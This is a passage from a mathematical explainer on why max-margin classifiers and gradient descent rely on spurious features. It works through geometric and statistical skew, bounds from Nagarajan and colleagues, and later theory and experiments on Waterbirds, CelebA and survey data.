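where $\kappa$ now uses $\tilde{\mathbf{v}}(S_{\mathrm{min}})$ in place of $\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{min}})$.

This limits the size of the spurious weight but not its sign. If the weight were negative, the spurious feature would lower the margins of majority points, and the invariant features would have to give that whole group a margin above 1. The norm of $\mathbf{w}$ would then exceed $\|\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{maj}})\|$, which is impossible if the classifier in the table has a norm no larger than $\|\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{maj}})\|$. Nagarajan and colleagues write this condition as $\kappa_2 \le \sqrt{1/4 - c_2^2}$, where $\kappa_2$ is the minority norm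 divided by the majority norm and $c_2$ is $1/(2B)$ divided by the majority norm. Unless $B$ is small, the condition requires the minority norm to be below about half the majority norm. When it holds, $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is positive and the lower bound applies to $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ itself.

The theorem as printed has $\kappa$ where the proof yields $\kappa^2$. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1, the printed bound, $1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa + c^2}$, is still true but looser, often much looser. The informal version in the paper's main text sets $B = 1$, drops $c$ and gives the bound $1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa}$. The squared form is better for predicting a classifier's behaviour from a measured $\kappa$.

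### The upper bound

A spurious weight of either sign lowers the margins of one group by $B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|$, so the invariant features must give that group a margin of at least $1 + B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|$. If the minority group is the cheaper one to separate ($\kappa_2 \le 1$), this costs a norm of at least $(1 + B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|)\,\|\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{min}})\|$. The max-margin classifier also has a norm of at most $\|\mathbf{v}(S)\|$, because ignoring the spurious feature is always an option. Together these give

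$$B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}| \le \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

The theorem adds a second limit, $B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}| \le B\,\|\mathbf{v}(S)\|$, which holds because no single weight can be larger than the norm of the whole vector.

On the four-point task, $\kappa$ is 1 and the upper bound is 0, which agrees with the direct calculation showing that the max-margin classifier ignores the background. The bound is also 0 for any dataset in which the two groups contain the same invariant inputs, however complicated those inputs are.

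Nagarajan and colleagues cautioned that they did not intend either bound to be numerically tight and had left out several possible improvements to keep the proof simple. One improvement to the upper bound uses the classifier built for the lower bound. Its norm is often well below $\|\mathbf{v}(S)\|$, and substituting it gives

$$B|w_{\mathrm{sp}}| \le \sqrt{4 + \frac{1}{B^2\,\|\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{min}})\|^2}} - 1$$

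when $\tilde{\mathbf{v}}(S_{\mathrm{min}})$ and $\mathbf{v}(S_{\mathrm{min}})$ have the same norm. For large $B$ the right-hand side approaches 1, so the spurious feature's contribution never goes far above the margin that every point needs.

### From the strength of the correlation to the spurious weight

The bounds explain why test accuracy on the digits fell as $p$ rose. As $p$ approaches 1, the minority group shrinks, $\kappa$ falls towards 0, and the lower bound approaches 1 if $c$ is small. Reversing the spurious feature of a majority point changes its margin by $-2B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$. This change is then about −2, so a margin of 1 becomes about −1.

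As an illustration, if the norm grew as the square root of the number of points, $\kappa$ would be $\sqrt{1-p}$, because the minority group holds a share $1 - p$ of the data. Ignoring $c$, the lower bound would be 0.37 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.8 at $p = 0.99$, and it would be uninformative below $p = 0.75$. If the norm grew more slowly, the same correlation would produce a smaller skew, so $p$ alone does not determine how much the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature.

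Nagarajan and colleagues argue that $\kappa$ approaches 1 as $p$ falls to 0.5, so the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards 0. This is only roughly right, because at $p = 0.5$ the smaller group still has only half the data. Under square-root growth, $\kappa$ would then be 0.71 and the upper bound 0.41. Symmetry is a better reason to expect little reliance on the spurious feature at $p = 0.5$. If both groups are random samples of the same size from the same distribution, neither sign of the spurious weight has an advantage on average.

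### An example with two distances

The simplest dataset with a geometric skew has one invariant feature. Let $B = 1$, and let the two classes be mirror images. The majority points nearest to the boundary have $x_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0.2y$ and $x_{\mathrm{sp}} = y$, so their invariant distance is 0.2. The nearest minority points have $x_{\mathrm{inv}} = y$ and $x_{\mathrm{sp}} = -y$, so their invariant distance is 1.

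Using the invariant feature alone, the minority needs a weight of 1 and the full dataset needs a weight of 5, so $\kappa = 0.2$. With both features available, the nearest points require

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.2\,w_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{sp}} &\ge 1 \quad \text{(majority)},\\
w_{\mathrm{inv}} - w_{\mathrm{sp}} &\ge 1 \quad \text{(minority)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The smallest-norm solution satisfies both constraints with equality. Adding the two equations gives $1.2\,w_{\mathrm{inv}} = 2$, so the max-margin weights are $w_{\mathrm{inv}} = 1.67$ and $w_{\mathrm{sp}} = 0.67$. Their norm is 1.8, compared with 5 for the classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

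If the correlation is reversed, every test point has the spurious value of the minority. A point at invariant distance $r$ then has a margin of $1.67r - 0.67$, which is negative whenever $r$ is below 0.4. The classifier therefore mislabels every such point, including the majority points at 0.2 that it labelled correctly in training. The drop in accuracy depends on how many test points lie that close. If the distances were spread evenly from 0.2 to 2.2, the classifier would mislabel a tenth of the test points.

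Replacing 0.2 with a general distance $\kappa$ and solving the same two equations gives

$$w_{\mathrm{inv}} = \frac{2}{1+\kappa}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{sp}} = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}.$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ these are 4/3 and 1/3, the weights for the hundred photographs with two odd angles. The exact weight makes it possible to check the bounds:

| $\kappa$ | Exact $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ | Lower bound with $\kappa^2$ | Lower bound as printed | Upper bound $1/\kappa - 1$ |
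|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 19 |

The lower bounds in the first two rows are negative before rounding up to 0. For $\kappa = 0.2$, the constant $c$ is 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1, and the lower bound is $1 - 2\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01} = 0.55$. The side condition holds because $\kappa_2$ is 0.2, well below the limit of 0.49. The squared form is close to the exact weight when the skew is severe, but useless when it is moderate. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the classifier clearly relies on the background, yet the bound allows a weight of 0. The upper bound is informative only near $\kappa = 1$. The improved version is 1.24 in every row, which is tighter when $\kappa$ is 0.2 or less.

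When $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ exceeds 0.5, reversing the spurious feature lowers a majority point's margin by more than 1, so the classifier mislabels the majority points whose training margin was exactly 1. In this example, $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ exceeds 0.5 when $\kappa$ is below a third. The lower bound guarantees that it exceeds 0.5 for any easy-to-learn task where $\sqrt{\kappa^2 + c^2}$ is below a quarter and the side condition holds.

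The distances 0.2 and 1 were chosen by hand, but sampling alone can produce such a gap. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses a task with the same two kinds of feature. The invariant feature is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and a fixed upper limit for positive points, and over the same range with the sign reversed for negative points. In small samples, the distance to the nearest minority point was much greater than 0.1, and it settled at 0.1 as the sample grew.

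If the upper limit is 1 and $p$ is 0.9, the nearest majority point in a sample of 100 is at about 0.11 and the nearest minority point is at about 0.18. $\kappa$ is then about 0.6 and the spurious weight about 0.25. With 10,000 points, both distances are close to 0.1 and the weight falls to about 0.004, even though the correlation is unchanged.

### The size of the spurious feature

The constant $c$ accounts for the size of the spurious feature. Since $1/\|\mathbf{v}(S)\|$ is the distance from the invariant-only boundary to the nearest training point, $c$ is half that distance divided by $B$. The lower bound is positive only if $c$ is below 0.5, so it is uninformative unless $B$ exceeds that distance. Nagarajan and colleagues explain this with two extreme cases. If $B$ is 0, there is effectively no spurious feature to use. If $\|\mathbf{v}(S)\|$ is close to 0, the invariant features already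 separate the data with almost no weight norm, so using the spurious feature can reduce the norm very little.

Holstege and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the covariance of the features. They rewrite the max-margin problem in whitened coordinates, which are rescaled so that the data vary equally in every direction, and find that the max-margin classifier favours directions in which the original data vary most. A feature that takes the values $+B$ and $-B$ equally often has a variance of $B^2$, so increasing $B$ makes the classifier favour that feature more.

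In the example with distances 0.2 and 1, this effect has a ceiling:

| $B$ | $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ | $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ | $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ | Mislabelled after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | none |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | points closer than 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.067 | 0.67 | points closer than 0.4 |

At $B = 0.1$, the minority points lie beyond the margin, so only the majority points constrain the classifier. The contribution $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ rises with $B$ until $B$ is about 0.28, then stays at 0.67. The table also shows that the spurious weight alone is a poor measure of reliance. When the feature keeps its training size, a spurious weight half as large as the invariant weight causes no errors at $B = 0.1$, while one that is 1/25 of the invariant weight causes many errors at $B = 10$.

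### A skew in survey data

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the account on data about people's eating habits and physical condition, using linear classifiers to distinguish lower from higher levels of obesity. They fitted the classifiers directly to 20 features, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The spurious feature was whether a person mainly used public transport. In the original data, this feature had almost no correlation with the label and accounted for only 0.008 of a max-margin classifier's total norm. The classifier labelled every test point correctly.

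The next training set was biased, with 581 people for whom the transport feature agreed with the label and 10 for whom it disagreed. The feature's share of the norm rose to 0.12. Test accuracy was 99.5% when the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% when it disagreed. As the theory requires, the norm needed to separate the data without the transport feature grew with the number of people.

A share of 0.12 can cause this many errors because $B$ is 1 here, so the contribution to the margin is 0.12 times the norm of the whole classifier. A norm of about 8 would bring that contribution to 1.

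Some of the errors may come from having less data, since the biased set had 591 people and the original training data had about 1,160. Nagarajan and colleagues did not report results for an unbiased set of the smaller size. However, the 42-point gap between the two test groups is hard to explain without the transport feature.

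## Why larger groups are costlier to separate

Nagarajan and colleagues could only guess why separating more points takes a larger norm. They suggested that larger samples may contain harder points. Later work offers two explanations. The first makes this guess precise and shows that it depends on the shape of the data's distribution. The second is that if the inputs contain enough irrelevant variation, the norm grows even when the invariant feature makes every point equally easy to classify.

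### Extreme points and tails

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses extreme value theory, the branch of probability about the largest and smallest values in a sample. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the two classes' convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing all their points). Only the outermost points shape a hull, so the boundary depends on how far those points lie from the rest of their class.

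That distance depends on the size of the sample and on the tails of the distribution. For distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the largest value typically lies this far from the mean:

| Distribution | Largest of 100 | Largest of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Uniform | 1.70 | 1.73 |

Suppose the invariant feature has class means at +5 and −5, and each class has 10,000 points, including 100 minority points. With Gaussian noise, the nearest minority points are about 5 − 2.51 = 2.49 from the boundary, and the nearest of all the points are about 1.15 from it, so the ratio $\kappa$ is 0.46. With uniform noise, $\kappa$ is 0.99, so there is almost no skew. The skew in the earlier uniform example likewise faded in larger samples because a large enough minority also has points near the distribution's hard edge.

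Chaudhuri and colleagues began with two classes of unequal size. Suppose there are 10,000 negative points centred at −4 and 100 positive points centred at +4, with Gaussian noise. The negative point closest to the positive class is typically at −0.15, and the positive point closest to the negative class at 1.49. The boundary is midway between them, at 0.67, whereas a boundary at 0 would treat the classes equally. A new positive point falls on the wrong side about 4 times in 10,000, roughly 14 times as often as with a boundary at 0. Discarding 9,900 of the negative points would bring the boundary back to about 0.

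Chaudhuri and colleagues proved a general version of this for distributions with Gaussian-like or exponential-like tails. (Their abstract calls these tails "heavy", but most statisticians would call them light.) If the class means are barely far enough apart to make the data separable, the error on the small class after discarding data is about one over the size of the large class. Without discarding, the error is between that and one over the size of the small class. For distributions with a hard edge, they proved only that training on all the data does at least as well as discarding some, with some fixed probability.

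### From classes to groups

With unequal groups inside balanced classes, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. In the model of Chaudhuri and colleagues, the invariant feature is centred at $+A$ or $-A$ depending on the label, the spurious feature is centred at $+B$ or $-B$, and the noise has the same distribution in every direction. Let $M_{\mathrm{maj}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{min}}$ be the typical distances of the outermost majority and minority points from their group's centre. For weights of total length 1, the smallest margins are about

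$$
\begin{aligned}
A\,w_{\mathrm{inv}} + B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}} - M_{\mathrm{maj}} &\quad \text{(majority)},\\
A\,w_{\mathrm{inv}} - B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}} - M_{\mathrm{min}} &\quad \text{(minority)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If $M_{\mathrm{maj}} - M_{\mathrm{min}}$ is at least $2B$, the majority has the smaller margin whatever the weights are. The max-margin classifier is then the one that the majority alone would produce, with weights in the ratio $A$ to $B$. This is essentially their theorem for distributions with tails. Their theorem for distributions without tails covers the opposite case, where the difference becomes negligible compared with $2B$ and the spurious weight goes to zero.

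In the cases in between, the spurious weight is approximately the smaller of the same two expressions, $(M_{\mathrm{maj}} - M_{\mathrm{min}})/2B$ and the weight that the majority alone would give it. With $A = 5$, $B = 2$ and Gaussian groups of 10,000 and 100 points, the spurious weight is 1.34/4 = 0.34 and the invariant weight is 0.94.

This tilt raises the error on new minority points about ninetyfold, but only from 0.3 to 27 in a million. The theory has this limitation in general, because Gaussian data with few dimensions are separable only if the classes are so far apart that almost any reasonable boundary makes few errors. The reliance on the spurious feature can also be mild. In the Gaussian example of Chaudhuri and colleagues, if the minority size is the square root of the majority size, the theorem applies only when the spurious weight is below 12% of the invariant weight.

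The results extend to inputs with many additional noise dimensions, assuming the outermost points lie about equally far out in every direction. The theorem for unequal classes also requires the majority's extremes to be more than four times as far out as the minority's. Gaussian extremes grow very slowly as the number of points increases, so this takes an enormous imbalance. The paper's example sets the minority size to the logarithm of the majority size. With 10 minority points, that requires about 22,000 majority points, and with 100, more than $10^{43}$.

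### Waterbirds and CelebA in four dimensions

Chaudhuri and colleagues then tested whether discarding data helps on real images when the classifier has only a few features. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs labeled as blond or non-blond, with gender as the spurious feature. They fine-tuned an image network (ResNet-50) on each dataset and compared it with a linear classifier fitted to its last-layer features after balancing the groups. They repeated the comparison with linear classifiers on only the top four principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, which accounted for about 99% of the variance.

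| Dataset | Features | Worst group, all data | Worst group, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | all 2,048 | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds | top four | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA | all 2,048 | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA | top four | 40% | 83% |

Restricting the classifier to four dimensions barely changed the results. With so few dimensions, it has little capacity to fit individual minority images, so most of the gap on these features must have another cause.

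Extreme points are one possible explanation for why discarding data helps. Histograms of the top feature in Waterbirds showed groups with tails, unlike a uniform distribution, but Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded only that the effect "might contribute" to the method's success. The groups may also overlap once only four dimensions are left, in which case no max-margin classifier exists and the result depends on how many points each group contributes to the loss. The network had also learned its features from the unbalanced data, which could have made the background prominent in them before the linear classifier was fitted.

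### Fitting the minority group through noise

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which no point is harder than any other. The invariant feature equals the label, and the spurious feature is $\pm B$, as in the four-point task. Each input also has $d - 2$ coordinates of standard Gaussian noise, independent of the label and the spurious feature. Without the noise, the max-margin classifier would ignore the spurious feature.

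With enough noise coordinates, the classifier can fit each training example individually, as in the 2020 analysis by Sagawa and colleagues. Two random vectors with many coordinates are almost perpendicular, so a weight vector aligned with one example's noise changes the output on that example a lot and on the others very little.

The proof's construction combines this with the spurious feature. Let $k$ be the number of minority points and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ the noise in point $i$.

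1. Put no weight on the invariant feature, and a weight of about $1/B$ on the spurious one. Majority points then have a margin of about 1, and minority points a margin of about −1.
2. Set the noise weights to $\gamma \sum_i y_i \boldsymbol{\delta}_i$, summing over the minority points only.
3. Each minority point's margin rises by about $\gamma d$, because its own noise vector is in the sum and has a squared length of about $d$.
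4. Each majority point's margin changes by a random amount of typical size $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$, because its noise vector is unrelated to those in the sum.
5. Choose $\gamma$ slightly above $2/d$, so that the minority margins rise from −1 to at least 1, and increase the spurious weight a little to cover the worst disturbance in the majority.

The gain grows in proportion to $d$ and the disturbance only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so the construction works better with more noise dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 points, 100 of them in the minority, with $d = 100{,}000$ and $B = 100$. With $\gamma = 2/d$, the minority margins rise by 2 and a typical majority margin changes by 0.06. After the adjustments in step 5, the whole classifier has a norm of about 0.08, compared with the norm of 1 required to use the invariant feature alone.

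The same example shows why the norm grows with the number of points. Using noise to fit one point takes a weight vector of length about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The vectors for different points are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and fitting $n$ points takes a norm of about $\sqrt{n/d}$ when $d$ is much larger than $n$. The norm is 0.03 for the minority and 0.10 for all 1,000 points. If the noise counts as part of the invariant input, $\kappa$ is about $\sqrt{k/n}$, or $\sqrt{1-p}$. The square-root growth that the previous section assumed for illustration follows here from the geometry of random vectors.

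Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier satisfies $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}} > w_{\mathrm{inv}}$, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, when the sample is large enough and

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\,k \ln(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

The first condition requires a strong correlation. The second provides enough noise dimensions to fit the minority without affecting the majority. The third makes the spurious feature large enough to classify the majority while adding little to the weight norm.

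This conclusion is stronger than saying that the spurious weight is positive, since a positive weight may cause no errors. When $B\,w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ exceeds $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$, the margins of new minority points are centred below zero, so the classifier gets at most half of them right. It can still classify every minority training point correctly, because it has fitted the noise in those points.

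### How much noise it takes

The theorem also covers models with fewer parameters than training points, which is notable because many earlier analyses had tied reliance on spurious features to overparameterisation. However, following the steps of the proof gives constants of $C_2 \approx 0.7$ and $C_1 \approx 5.6$ million, so a thousand training points with a single minority point would need about 45 million dimensions. With fewer dimensions than samples, the minority would have to be less than one in a hundred million. The true requirements are surely much milder, since the proof does not optimise the constants.

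Puli and colleagues also simulated a much more ordinary case, with 300 dimensions, $B = 10$, and 1,000 training points with a 90% correlation. They trained a linear classifier by gradient descent on the logistic loss and tested it with the correlation flipped to 10%. After 50,000 passes through the data, it had 100% training accuracy and under 40% test accuracy. Accuracy on new points was about 90% for the majority group and 30% for the minority group.

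They attributed this to the max-margin classifier, but their proof does not establish that at this size. With about 100 minority points and 300 dimensions, the noise weights in the construction have a squared norm of at least about $4k/d = 1.3$, while a classifier can separate the data using the invariant feature alone with a squared norm of 1. The simulation therefore shows what gradient descent did in 50,000 passes, and some of the failure may come from slow convergence, even though the training loss had fallen to around $10^{-9}$.

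Noise cannot cause this failure in the limit if the spurious and noise features cannot separate the training data by themselves. If the invariant weight were below 1, those features would have to supply the rest of every point's margin, so they would separate the data without the invariant feature. The invariant weight must therefore be at least 1, and the classifier of least norm uses only the invariant feature. With a fixed number of noise dimensions and a fixed correlation, the spurious and noise features eventually fail to separate the data as the sample grows, because there are too many minority points to fit.

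Penalising large weights did not solve the problem in their simulations. With 800 dimensions, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, while larger penalties reduced accuracy below its level with no penalty. They argue that limiting the norm favours the spurious feature, which has ten times the scale of the invariant one. They proposed losses that encourage equal margins on all points instead. A neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 3,000 points with 100 dimensions, also stayed below 50% test accuracy after 40,000 passes.

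### High-dimensional theory since 2024

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) states the contrast as a theorem for a similar task with slightly noisy features. The classifier ends up relying on the invariant feature alone if the noise particular to each example vanishes, but predicts the spurious attribute on new points if that noise remains. The second part requires the number of noise dimensions to be much larger than $\ln n$, which makes any two noise vectors nearly perpendicular. This condition looks too weak. A million training points with a 90% correlation include 100,000 minority points, and a few hundred noise dimensions far exceed $\ln n$ but cannot fit that many points individually.

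*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) describes the training data more precisely, for Gaussian classes of unequal size when the number of samples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. On new points, the max-margin classifier's outputs follow a normal curve within each class. On training points they follow the same curve, except for points that would have fallen short of the margin. The classifier uses the extra dimensions to move their outputs exactly onto the margin.

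In a simulation with 10,000 samples, 4,000 dimensions and a minority class of 15%, more than half of the minority points ended up on the margin. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to an "overfitting budget" shared by the two classes, which shifts the margin disproportionately for the smaller class. They found the same cut-off curve in gene-expression data, image features and text features.

These results limit the extreme-value account. With few dimensions, a handful of outermost points determines the boundary. When the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of samples, a large share of the minority lies on the margin, so the most extreme points no longer determine the boundary alone. Classes that overlap substantially in the population can also be separable in the training set, so test errors can be large, unlike those in the low-dimensional Gaussian model. However, the theory of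 Lyu and colleagues covers minority classes, and its results may not carry over unchanged to a minority group spread over both classes.

In an experiment on groups, Holstege and colleagues varied the number of noise coordinates in a task like that of Bayat and colleagues, with 1,000 training points. They kept the expected squared length of each noise vector at 400, so adding coordinates only reduced how much fitting one point disturbed the others, without increasing how much the classifier could gain on the point it was fitting. Accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation still fell as they added coordinates, as the noise account predicts.

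Their theorem also shows that having many noise dimensions is not enough to cause the failure. It covers the max-margin classifier on whitened data, with more noise coordinates than samples. At the settings of their simulation, the formulas give a typical margin contribution of 0.97 for the invariant feature and 0.02 for the spurious feature. Whitening removes the difference in scale that let the classifier use the spurious feature and the noise with small weights. The failure therefore requires a favourable scale as well as enough dimensions, which matches the condition on $B$ in the theorem of Puli and colleagues.

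Trained networks show signs of the same behaviour. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the fitting of minority examples to a small set of neurons. Interfering with these neurons substantially lowered accuracy on the minority group but had little effect on the majority group.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts agree that adding majority points to a fixed minority usually makes the skew worse. They differ on most other changes to the data:

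| Change to the training data | If extreme points cause the skew | If noise fitting causes the skew |
|---|---|---|
| More points in both groups, same correlation | Depends on the tails | Skew disappears once the noise can no longer fit the minority |
| Hard edges instead of tails | Skew nearly disappears in large samples | Little change |
| More irrelevant dimensions | Little change | Larger skew |
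| Only a few strong features kept | Skew remains | Skew disappears |

Collecting more data at the same correlation can therefore help a little or a lot. Suppose the points are Gaussian, with nine majority points for every minority point. With 100 minority points, the outermost majority point is typically 0.70 standard deviations further out than the outermost minority point. With 100,000 minority points, the gap is still 0.46. With exponential tails, the gap does not shrink, because it depends only on the ratio of the group sizes. Noise fitting can stop with much less additional data, because it depends on the number of minority points relative to the number of usable dimensions.

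Noise fitting is a plausible cause in the digit experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues, because the inputs had many more random features than there were images. But those features all come from the same few hundred pixels, so they are far from independent noise, and unusual digits could also contribute. The survey data had only 20 features, which makes it hard to fit the ten minority points without affecting the fit to the majority. Unusual people near the boundary between the two levels of obesity are a more likely cause there. Measuring $\kappa$ again with only the few strongest features would help distinguish the two explanations, if the data remain separable.

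## Measuring the statistical skew during training

The geometric skew determines how much the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature, but training only approaches that classifier. The four-point task has no geometric skew ($\kappa = 1$), and its max-margin classifier ignores the background at every $p$ below 1. Nagarajan and colleagues used gradient descent to train a linear classifier on 2,048 points from this task, with logistic loss, $B = 1$ and a step size of 0.001. Even after long training, the weight on the background still made up a noticeable share of the total norm. The share was larger for larger $p$ and seemed to have stopped falling.

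They traced this to a **statistical skew**, meaning that the majority group counts for more in the training loss than the minority group, either because it has more points or because each of its points has a larger weight. If all points have equal weight, $p$ measures the skew directly. Otherwise the same formulas hold with $p$ as the majority's share of the total weight.

### The first step

Training starts with all weights at zero, so every point has a margin of 0 and pulls equally hard. Under the exponential loss, the first step moves the weights in the direction of the average of $y\,\mathbf{x}$. In the four-point task, $y\,x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is 1 at every point, so the invariant weight gets a push of 1. The product $y\,x_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is $+B$ in the majority and $-B$ in the minority, so the spurious weight gets a push of

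$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B.$$

For the hundred cow and camel photographs ($p = 0.9$, $B = 1$), this is 0.8, so after one step the background has 80% as much weight as the animal's shape. The logistic loss halves both pushes, so their ratio stays the same.

After a single step, every photograph already has a positive margin, so training accuracy is 100%. Stopping training when accuracy stops improving would leave the ratio at 0.8.

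Later gradients are too small to change the ratio quickly. The gradient for the invariant weight falls to about a tenth of its initial value by $t = 10$ and to about a thousandth by $t = 1{,}000$, where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps.

### The exact solution

If the steps are very small, the weights follow a differential equation, which Nagarajan and colleagues solved for $B = 1$. The average exponential loss is

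$$L = p\,e^{-(w_{\mathrm{inv}}+w_{\mathrm{sp}})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\mathrm{inv}}-w_{\mathrm{sp}})}.$$

The exponents contain the majority margin $m_{\mathrm{maj}} = w_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ and the minority margin $m_{\mathrm{min}} = w_{\mathrm{inv}} - w_{\mathrm{sp}}$. Differentiating the loss and adding or subtracting the two weight updates gives one equation for each margin:

$$\frac{dm_{\mathrm{maj}}}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-m_{\mathrm{maj}}}, \qquad \frac{dm_{\mathrm{min}}}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-m_{\mathrm{min}}}.$$

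It follows that $e^{m_{\mathrm{maj}}}$ grows at the constant rate $2p$ and $e^{m_{\mathrm{min}}}$ at the constant rate $2(1-p)$. Both start at 1, so

$$w_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{sp}} = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_{\mathrm{inv}} - w_{\mathrm{sp}} = \ln(1+2(1-p)t).$$

The equations decouple only when $B = 1$. In that case, multiplying each point by its label gives $(1, 1)$ for every majority point and $(1, -1)$ for every minority point. These vectors are perpendicular, so a step along one raises that group's margin and leaves the other group's unchanged.

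Half the sum of the two solutions is the invariant weight, and half the difference is the spurious weight:

| Time $t$ | $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ at $p=0.9$ | $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ at $p=0.9$ | Ratio $w_{\mathrm{sp}}/w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ at $p=0.9$ | Ratio at $p=0.6$ | Ratio at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
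| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 1 million | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 5.8 billion | 21.97 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At a step size of 0.001, reaching $t = 1{,}000$ takes a million steps. The time needed to bring the ratio down to a small value $r$ is approximately

$$t \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(2r)}.$$

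Halving the target ratio therefore roughly squares the time needed to reach it. At $p = 0.9$, the ratio falls to 0.1 when $t$ is about 98,000 and to 0.05 when $t$ is nearly 6 billion. At $p = 0.99$, it reaches 0.05 when $t$ is about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

Nagarajan and colleagues also derived simpler bounds that hold at every $t$:

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1+2p}{3-2p}}{\ln(1+3\max(t,1))} \;\le\; \frac{w_{\mathrm{sp}}}{w_{\mathrm{inv}}} \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln(1+2t)}.$$

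At $p = 0.9$ and $t = 1{,}000$ these are 0.11 and 0.29, on either side of the exact 0.17.

### The spurious weight never shrinks

The spurious weight in the table rises to 1.10 and stays there. The ratio falls only because the invariant weight keeps growing.

The level follows from the loss. For any fixed $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$, the loss is lowest at

$$w_{\mathrm{sp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

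which is 1.10 at $p = 0.9$ and 2.30 at $p = 0.99$. At this weight, the majority's nine-to-one advantage in numbers exactly balances the stronger pull of each minority point.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain the failure by arguing that gradient descent picks up the correlation early in training and that later gradients are too weak to remove it. The exact solution supports only part of this explanation. The early steps do explain why the spurious weight appears so quickly, but under the exponential loss, later gradients never push it back towards zero. A better starting point does not prevent the reliance, because if a classifier started with a large invariant weight and no spurious weight, its spurious weight would still grow towards 1.10, only more slowly.

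Like early stopping, a penalty on large weights can preserve the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature by keeping the invariant weight from outgrowing the spurious one.

### When the reliance causes errors

With $B = 1$, the minority margin $\ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$ is positive as soon as training begins, so the ratio is always below 1. Swapping the backgrounds at test time turns majority points into minority points, and the classifier also gets those right. The statistical skew alone therefore causes no errors on these four points, at any $p$ below 1 and after any amount of training.

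The classifier makes errors only if the invariant feature is weaker or the spurious feature is larger at test time than in training. The earlier cow with a shape value of 0.4 has a margin of $0.4\,w_{\mathrm{inv}} - w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ on sand, so the classifier mislabels it until the ratio $w_{\mathrm{sp}}/w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ drops below 0.4. The ratio reaches 0.4 at about $t = 17$ for $p = 0.9$ and about $t = 1{,}500$ for $p = 0.99$. If the shape keeps its full value but the background grows, the classifier at $p = 0.9$ and $t = 1{,}000$ makes errors once the background is about six times its training size.

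A spurious feature that is already large in training can cause errors without any such change. The first step gives a minority point a margin proportional to $1 - (2p-1)B^2$, which is negative when

$$(2p-1)B^2 > 1.$$

At $p = 0.9$, this happens when $B$ exceeds about 1.12. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a matching result for very wide networks that stay close to their starting weights. If the strength of the spurious feature times $2p - 1$ exceeds the strength of the invariant feature, then for some initial period the expected margin is negative for every minority point and positive for every majority point. The theorem does not give the length of this period.

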